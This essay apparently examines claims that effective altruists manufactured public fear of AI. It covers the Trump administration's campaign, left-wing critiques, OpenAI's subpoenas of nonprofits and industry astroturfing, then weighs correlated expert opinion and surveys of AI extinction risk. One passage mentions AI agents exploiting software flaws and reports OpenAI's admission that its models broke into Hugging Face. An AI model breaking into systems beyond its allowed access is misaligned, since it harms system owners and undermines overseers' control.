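Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was attacking EA months before the September campaign. Forlini quotes his remark about the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" alongside the Pentagon's September post, but Hegseth wrote it on 27 February 2026, when he announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's quarrel with EA therefore began as a contract dispute, five months before AI employees published their letter on pacing.

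The accusation became a wider campaign after Jacob Coxon's resignation and what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls an "online panic". The account of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". According to Scribner, Michael told Fox News that an ideology he called "pretty dystopian" was behind the campaign for AI safety. On 17 September, Gold's Semafor exclusive *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) reported that the administration was using pro-AI memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

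This was an open campaign by the standards for coordination, because officials of one government attacked the same small movement within days of each other, mostly under their own names. Governments routinely do this, and it is no more sinister than a thousand employees signing the same letter.

Trump also called for an "AI Force" to fight "doomers", which set off a contest among officials and executives to become his next AI czar, according to *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026). People competing for that job had a reason to attack effective altruists, whatever they privately thought of them. Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast *All-In*, was already an adviser. The headline of *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) links the podcast to the president's policy, but a shared outlook is weaker evidence of Sacks's influence than a draft speech or a briefing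 would be.

The memo about EA began to circulate in the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, report that it was written by an unnamed political adviser to Trump who doesn't work in the White House. eNCA calls it "a White House memo", which makes it sound more official than it was. The adviser wrote it with Trump in mind and included a list of things likely to annoy conservatives, such as veganism, abortion and rights for "digital minds". The memo names Dario and Daniela Amodei and calls their ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot", but it does not directly connect Dario Amodei to the ideas on the list.

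The memo appeared about a week after the Pentagon's post, so it probably didn't start the campaign, though finding an earlier draft could change that conclusion. The memo is better evidence of how Trump's allies meant to continue the campaign. A source close to the administration told Axios that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation", and other sources said that Trump's surrogates saw him as an easy target because of his politics.

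That week another group, Foundation for Freedom Online, blamed different people. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) presents AI safety as the successor to a "censorship industry" that policed social media. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 proposed limits on Trump's Facebook account, such as a seven-day delay on posts, and in 2023 joined a committee that advised OpenAI on ten grants of $100,000. Both facts are easy to check, but a $1 million programme on public participation in AI rules can't explain much of the fear of AI. The group also says that the RAND Corporation gets more than half of its money from the US government. If so, RAND depends less on EA donors than other accusers suggest.

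### The critique from the left

The best-known version of the accusation from the left appears in a 2024 paper by Gebru and Émile Torres on the "TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a hope of using technology to create a superior kind of being. They trace that hope to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the same ideas inspired both the race to build superintelligent AI and the fear that it will kill everyone.

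These movements do share people and money. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a leading transhumanist before he influenced EA. But the acronym TESCREAL groups Yudkowsky with people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible. If both wanting AI and fearing it count as evidence of the ideology's influence, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against that influence. The theory is more useful for explaining how people came to believe superintelligence was possible than for predicting which policies they support.

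Jacobin had been criticising effective altruists since 2015, when it argued that their charity left capitalism untouched. In October 2026, the *New Republic* article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) made a related charge, that the Silicon Valley elite embraced EA because it justified an "antisocial oligarchy". This may explain why some rich people like EA, since its usual pledge of a tenth of income would leave a billionaire very rich. It explains less well why Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are giving billions away. The article also describes the Pentagon's post as "seemingly unprompted", which overlooks Hegseth's statement in February and the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation.

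Accusers on both sides think a few billionaires have bought too much influence, and they often cite the same facts. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) retells *Politico*'s findings about the Horizon fellows and claims that Open Philanthropy's money was "being laundered" through Horizon. The Bull Moose Project similarly accuses EA groups of laundering donors' intentions through the language of safety. The word "laundered" is unfair to Open Philanthropy, which had disclosed the first placements itself.

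The accusers disagree about what the influence is for. Sacks says effective altruists want rules that would cripple American AI companies, whereas Naked Capitalism says their policies favour Silicon Valley. They also disagree about China. Jacobin accused effective altruists of stoking tensions with Beijing through limits on chip exports, while Leamer says "doomers" will make America fall behind. Both could be partly right, because export controls slow Chinese companies and a domestic slowdown would hold back American ones. But the same policy can't both cripple American AI companies and protect them, so Sacks and Naked Capitalism need to say which policy they mean.

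*Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the European nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, is more moderate. The nonprofit says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects when superintelligence gets "outsized attention", because existing models already need rules. One can accept this objection without believing that anyone manufactured the fear.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had its own theory about who was behind its critics, and it could use a lawsuit to test that theory. Elon Musk had sued to stop the company from restructuring as a more conventional business. During the case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported in October 2025. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

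OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing the groups, but it asked for much more. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time with a demand for private messages, including those with lawmakers about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI asked about everyone his group had discussed the restructuring with, including journalists and congressional offices.

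Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, so it was reasonable to ask who paid for its work. That was a fair reason to ask about funding, but a state safety bill had little to do with the lawsuit. Calvin and Johnston both denied that Musk funded their groups. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked, he would have answered "man I wish". Joshua Achiam, who then worked at OpenAI, said publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

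In the public argument that October, OpenAI produced no document showing that Musk had paid Encode or the Midas Project. He had given money to the Future of Life Institute, which had disclosed this years earlier. OpenAI also suspected a different culprit from the one Sacks named. Musk's gifts might support OpenAI's suspicion, but they wouldn't show that effective altruists had organised the critics.

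### Who pays the accusers

Several prominent accusers have money in AI. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz have donated to Leading the Future. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Sacks still had hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI, though his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. These interests are a reason to check the accusers' claims, just as an EA grant is a reason to check a think tank's.

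The Bull Moose Project is harder to classify, but it looks more like a populist group that dislikes Anthropic than a front for the AI industry. According to Pixel Envy, it shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, a Trump-aligned body to which the president gave $1 million. Pixel Envy treats the group as a backer of OpenAI's position, but the group's other work suggests a broader agenda. Its quarterly update praises an antitrust bill aimed at the largest technology companies and lists an article called "Everyone Hates Data Centers".

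The accusers also copied from one another, usually with credit.

| Figure or idea | Earlier source | Later use | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.9 billion already spent | Bull Moose Project, April 2026 | *New York Post*, that week; Washington Examiner, May | Both name the source |
| Anthropic seeks "regulatory capture" | Sacks, October 2025 | Bull Moose Project, April 2026 | Names Sacks |
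| Fellows in Congress and federal departments | *Politico*, October 2023 | Naked Capitalism, that month; Bull Moose Project, April 2026 | One quotes *Politico*; the other lists three of the same departments |
| EA puts strangers before one's own people | Compact, July 2026 | Pirate Wires, 30 July; the memo, September | Pirate Wires reprinted Compact's essay and named the source; nothing links the memo to either |

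Compact's essay begins by observing that "your daughter's smile" is dearer to you than a stranger's. Pirate Wires, which reprinted the essay, describes EA as a movement that asks Americans "to care less about america". The memo's phrase "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" is similar, but its author could have got the idea from Peter Singer's books and the reference to shrimp from the EA Forum.

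### What they planned and what they found out

The founding of the super PAC Leading the Future is better evidence of joint planning than anything Sacks has shown about EA. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Greg Brockman and Chris Lehane of OpenAI discussed the need for industry-friendly policies with Andreessen's head of government affairs before the group began. OpenAI says that Brockman donated personally and that the company doesn't direct the group. Planning a super PAC is ordinary politics, and Leading the Future discloses its donors.

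Some of what its sister group did is harder to defend. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The journalist Taylor Lorenz discovered this when the agency tried to hire her. Johnston separately found that the group had paid a contractor that used fake AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said a vendor had done this without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

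Lorenz and Johnston also linked Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posed as an alarmed opponent of AI and posted a picture of an assault rifle. If Build American AI ran that account, that was worse than astroturfing, because it made real critics look violent. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* makes a stronger claim in its headline than in its text, which says only that the accounts were "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. Johnston also had a grievance against OpenAI, which had subpoenaed his group. Payment records would show who was responsible.

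EA-linked donors also pay for media. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by April 2026 the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month. That would buy 20 videos a month at the rate Lorenz was offered. At that pace, the institute would take more than eight years to spend the $10 million that Build American AI budgeted for one campaign. The institute advertises its programme openly, but viewers also need to know whether each video names its sponsor.

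The accusers have a stronger case about journalism. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* describes how the Tarbell Center, which gets a significant part of its money from Coefficient Giving, pays reporters to cover AI for up to two years inside newsrooms such as Bloomberg, *Time* and the *Guardian*. Readers should know about this funding, including when the stories embarrass the industry. NBC News, which reported on OpenAI's subpoenas, has hosted Tarbell fellows. To show that the money influenced the coverage, a critic would have to compare the fellows' stories with those of other reporters on the same desks.

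The evidence is thinner for claims about data centres. Amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* concedes that the case against the campaigners rests more on "motive plus mechanism" than on documents, a fair warning that few of the other accusers have given.

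## What an argument's origin says about its truth

AI could still be dangerous even if the accusers were right about everything, and effective altruists had thought up the arguments, paid for the campaigns and coached the witnesses. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy. Nazi Germany, for example, was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and its scientists were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer. This history had no bearing on whether smoking is harmful, but the tobacco industry brought it up when Western countries later considered bans of their own, according to Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021).

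### When origin matters

People also make the opposite mistake of treating sincerity as evidence that a position is right. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed she couldn't win without it. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had instead lost her donations, we might admire her courage, but her courage wouldn't make the position right. Similarly, Jacob Coxon was probably sincere, but he could still be mistaken, as sincere people often are.

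A belief's origin does matter when we have to take somebody's word for it. In another of Klement's examples, someone with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat in daylight from a few feet away. Because we know how that person formed the belief, we can infer that the cat is there without looking ourselves.

Some claims about AI don't require that kind of trust. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that two sets of tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show AI agents finding and exploiting flaws in real software. A sceptic with access to the agents can repeat such tests and see whether the attacks work. The results don't depend on who employs Song or who helped to organise the letter. OpenAI's admission that its models broke into Hugging Face is separate evidence for the same claim.

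According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophe for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. Nobody can test this estimate by experiment, so it is reasonable to ask what he knows that others don't, how accurate his earlier forecasts were, and whether his friends or his company's interests have influenced him. If he publishes his reasons, readers can check those and rely less on trusting him.

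Klement also describes a kind of argument that depends entirely on a belief's origin. We infer that the belief is probably true because its truth best explains why people hold it. "So many AI scientists are worried that there must be something in it" is an example. Critics can fairly answer it with a rival explanation, such as that the scientists got the worry from people with EA grants. If the critics are right, the scientists' worry is no longer much evidence of danger.

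An unreliable source's warning about AI is not evidence that AI is safe. Klement compares unreliable sources to a magic eight-ball, which answers questions at random and is still right half the time. To conclude that a claim is false because effective altruists made it, a critic would have to show that they are usually wrong. The comparison is limited because an eight-ball is right half the time only when "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true. Someone who discards all testimony about AI should use the odds that the other evidence supports, and those odds might be low for human extinction.

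### How many witnesses 1,171 people amount to

The 29 July copy of the employees' letter had 1,171 signatories. If they all learned about AI from the same few sources, they may share the same mistakes, and counting them as 1,171 independent witnesses would overstate the evidence.

Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose *n* witnesses each estimate some quantity. Their errors average out to zero in the long run and have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two witnesses have correlation *r*. The variance of the witnesses' average is then:

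σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

The average of *m* witnesses with unrelated errors has variance σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent witnesses who would be just as informative:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The table applies this to the letter and to a smaller group, the 59 AI safety leaders who answered a survey in February 2026.

| Correlation *r* | 59 people are worth | 1,171 people are worth | Any number of people are worth at most |
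|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the signatories' errors have a correlation of just 0.01, which would be hard to notice, the letter provides as much evidence as fewer than a tenth as many independent signatories would. At 0.1, it adds only about one independent voice to what the 59 leaders provide by themselves. A single equally well-informed outsider with unrelated errors would add almost as much as the other 1,112 people. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the upper limits on the information dependent sources can provide tend to be "remarkably low".

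The formula assumes that the witnesses are equally accurate, that we take a simple average of their estimates, and that every pair has the same correlation. The last assumption is unrealistic, since two colleagues on one OpenAI team surely have more in common than either has with someone at Meta, but for a simple average we can use the mean correlation over all pairs as *r*. A more serious problem is that the signatories endorsed a short text, some of them for quite different reasons, and didn't estimate anything. The results are therefore only a rough warning against counting names.

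The value of *r* is also hard to estimate, because it measures shared errors, not shared opinions. The 1,171 people would agree with one another whether they were all right or all wrong for the same reason. To estimate *r*, we would need many past forecasts by the same people on similar questions, together with the outcomes, and nobody has such a record for human extinction.

Language models are a good example of agreement that proves little. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 of them for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When human AI researchers answered the same question, the middle nine-tenths of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' answers vary far less, but the models probably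 learned from many of the same texts, including published surveys of those researchers. Kauk says the models' answers are "not independent judgments".

The discount applies whether or not anyone has ties to EA, because people at one company also share managers, internal test results and a professional culture. The letter still has some value. Agreement among ten independent insiders would be strong evidence that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, because insiders can see the work being done. They have much less of an advantage in predicting whether that work will end in disaster.

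### Opinion outside the network

Asking people outside the network is more useful than collecting more signatures inside it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed people who had published at six leading AI research venues. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked a larger group an open question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the most recent forecasts, from a standing panel of AI experts.

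| Who answered | What they were asked | Result | Who paid for or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders in AI safety, February 2026 | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% | The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the summit they were attending |
| 655 AI researchers, October 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5% | Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid |
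| 3,718 AI researchers, summer 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk | University College London ran it |
| Panel of AI experts, May and June 2026 | Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | The Forecasting Research Institute ran it, with a grant from Open Philanthropy |

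The safety leaders' 25% includes nuclear war and pandemics, so it isn't directly comparable with the researchers' 5%. The expert panel's question also differs, because it includes catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity without ending it but excludes those in which people lose control of their future without mass deaths. People answering the University College London question rank their worries, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still worry most about fraud.

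The safety leaders seem more worried than the others, as you would expect of people who chose to work on the problem. Someone who knew the field complained that the guest list favoured people who already agreed, and an organiser accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found an even stronger effect at Harvard, where the audience's median estimate before the event was between 40% and 60%.

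Researchers' opinions may also have changed since 2023. In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites, more than half of respondents put the risk at 10% or higher.

Small changes in wording affect the answers. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% when the question covered any way AI might cause extinction or disempowerment, but 10% when it mentioned only loss of control, one of those ways. Different people answered the two questions, but loss of control still can't be a more likely cause than all the causes combined. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold depending on how the question was asked. Some researchers object to the survey itself. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*)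 that it encouraged "baseless speculation" without saying how extinction would come about.

Money with EA ties supported all the surveys in the table that asked for a probability, except perhaps the leaders' own. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, the grant for the expert panel was $1,071,000 over two years. AI Impacts, an interested party, replies in its *FAQ* that such funding is easy to find, so the people who run the 2023 survey have little reason to please any particular donor. A better reply is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Anyone can check this in the public, anonymised data.

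The Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, has also published figures that give little support to the case for alarm. In its 2022 study, superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The funding evidently didn't guarantee an alarming result. It could still influence which questions researchers ask, and a survey about extinction will lead to news coverage of the subject.

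AI Impacts and the University College London team also disagree about which of their surveys of researchers is better. AI Impacts says that 15% of the people it contacted took part, compared with only 4% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the London survey, counting everyone who started it (7,595 of 99,516 people). They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people contacted.

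A good record on short-term questions is a reason to trust a forecaster on longer-term ones. But Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a bad miss by the expert panel. The median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. Later scores could be lower because the test's problems change over time, but the miss is a reason to give more weight to the panel's 10% for rapid progress than to its 2% for slow progress.

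### Who gains from warnings and denials

A financial interest is also part of a claim's origin. It gives a person a reason to say something whether or not it's true, which makes their word weaker evidence. Suppose an investor in AI would deny the danger with probability 0.9 if AI were safe and 0.8 if it were dangerous. The denial favours safety by a ratio of only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. If someone with no stake would deny it with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the ratio is 3. (The numbers are invented.)

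David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture implies that AI companies warn of danger to win favourable rules. But Scott Alexander pointed out that their leaders gave these warnings before they had companies to protect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an early blog post in which Sam Altman described a machine that doesn't care about us and "wipes us out" while pursuing some other goal.

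One would also expect people in the industry to be more alarmed than academics, but O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than those elsewhere to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. Most company researchers don't run frontier companies, though, and a chief executive might see an advantage in regulation that an ordinary engineer doesn't.

The letter is also slight evidence against the charge. If its signatories wanted rules that would protect the largest companies from competition, people at smaller companies had a good reason not to sign, but John Schulman signed it while at one of them, Thinking Machines.

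Self-interest explains the companies' choice of rules better than it explains their warnings. The bill that Anthropic circulated would have overridden some state laws and made it hard for the government to block a model. Such a bill might come from a company that expected regulation and wanted it to be mild, but hardly from one trying to frighten Congress into strict rules. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that foreign policy experts rank regulatory capture among their top concerns. The worry is therefore common well beyond Sacks's circle, but that doesn't show that the companies' warnings are insincere.

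The claim about opponents of regulation is that they deny the danger to avoid rules. Marc Andreessen and other donors to Leading the Future have money at stake, and their denials are what one would expect from people in their position. The industry researchers' lower level of worry also fits this claim. But self-interest can't fully explain scepticism, because superforecasters and academics such as van Erven are sceptical and have no obvious stake in avoiding rules. Leading the Future also doesn't oppose all rules, since it wants a single national framework. Its interests, like Anthropic's, are easier to see in the kind of rules it prefers.

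Setting aside everyone with a financial stake in AI wouldn't settle the question. Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works for Google, puts the risk at 50%, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, while the superforecasters' median was below 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people worked together to understand such disagreements. The worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.
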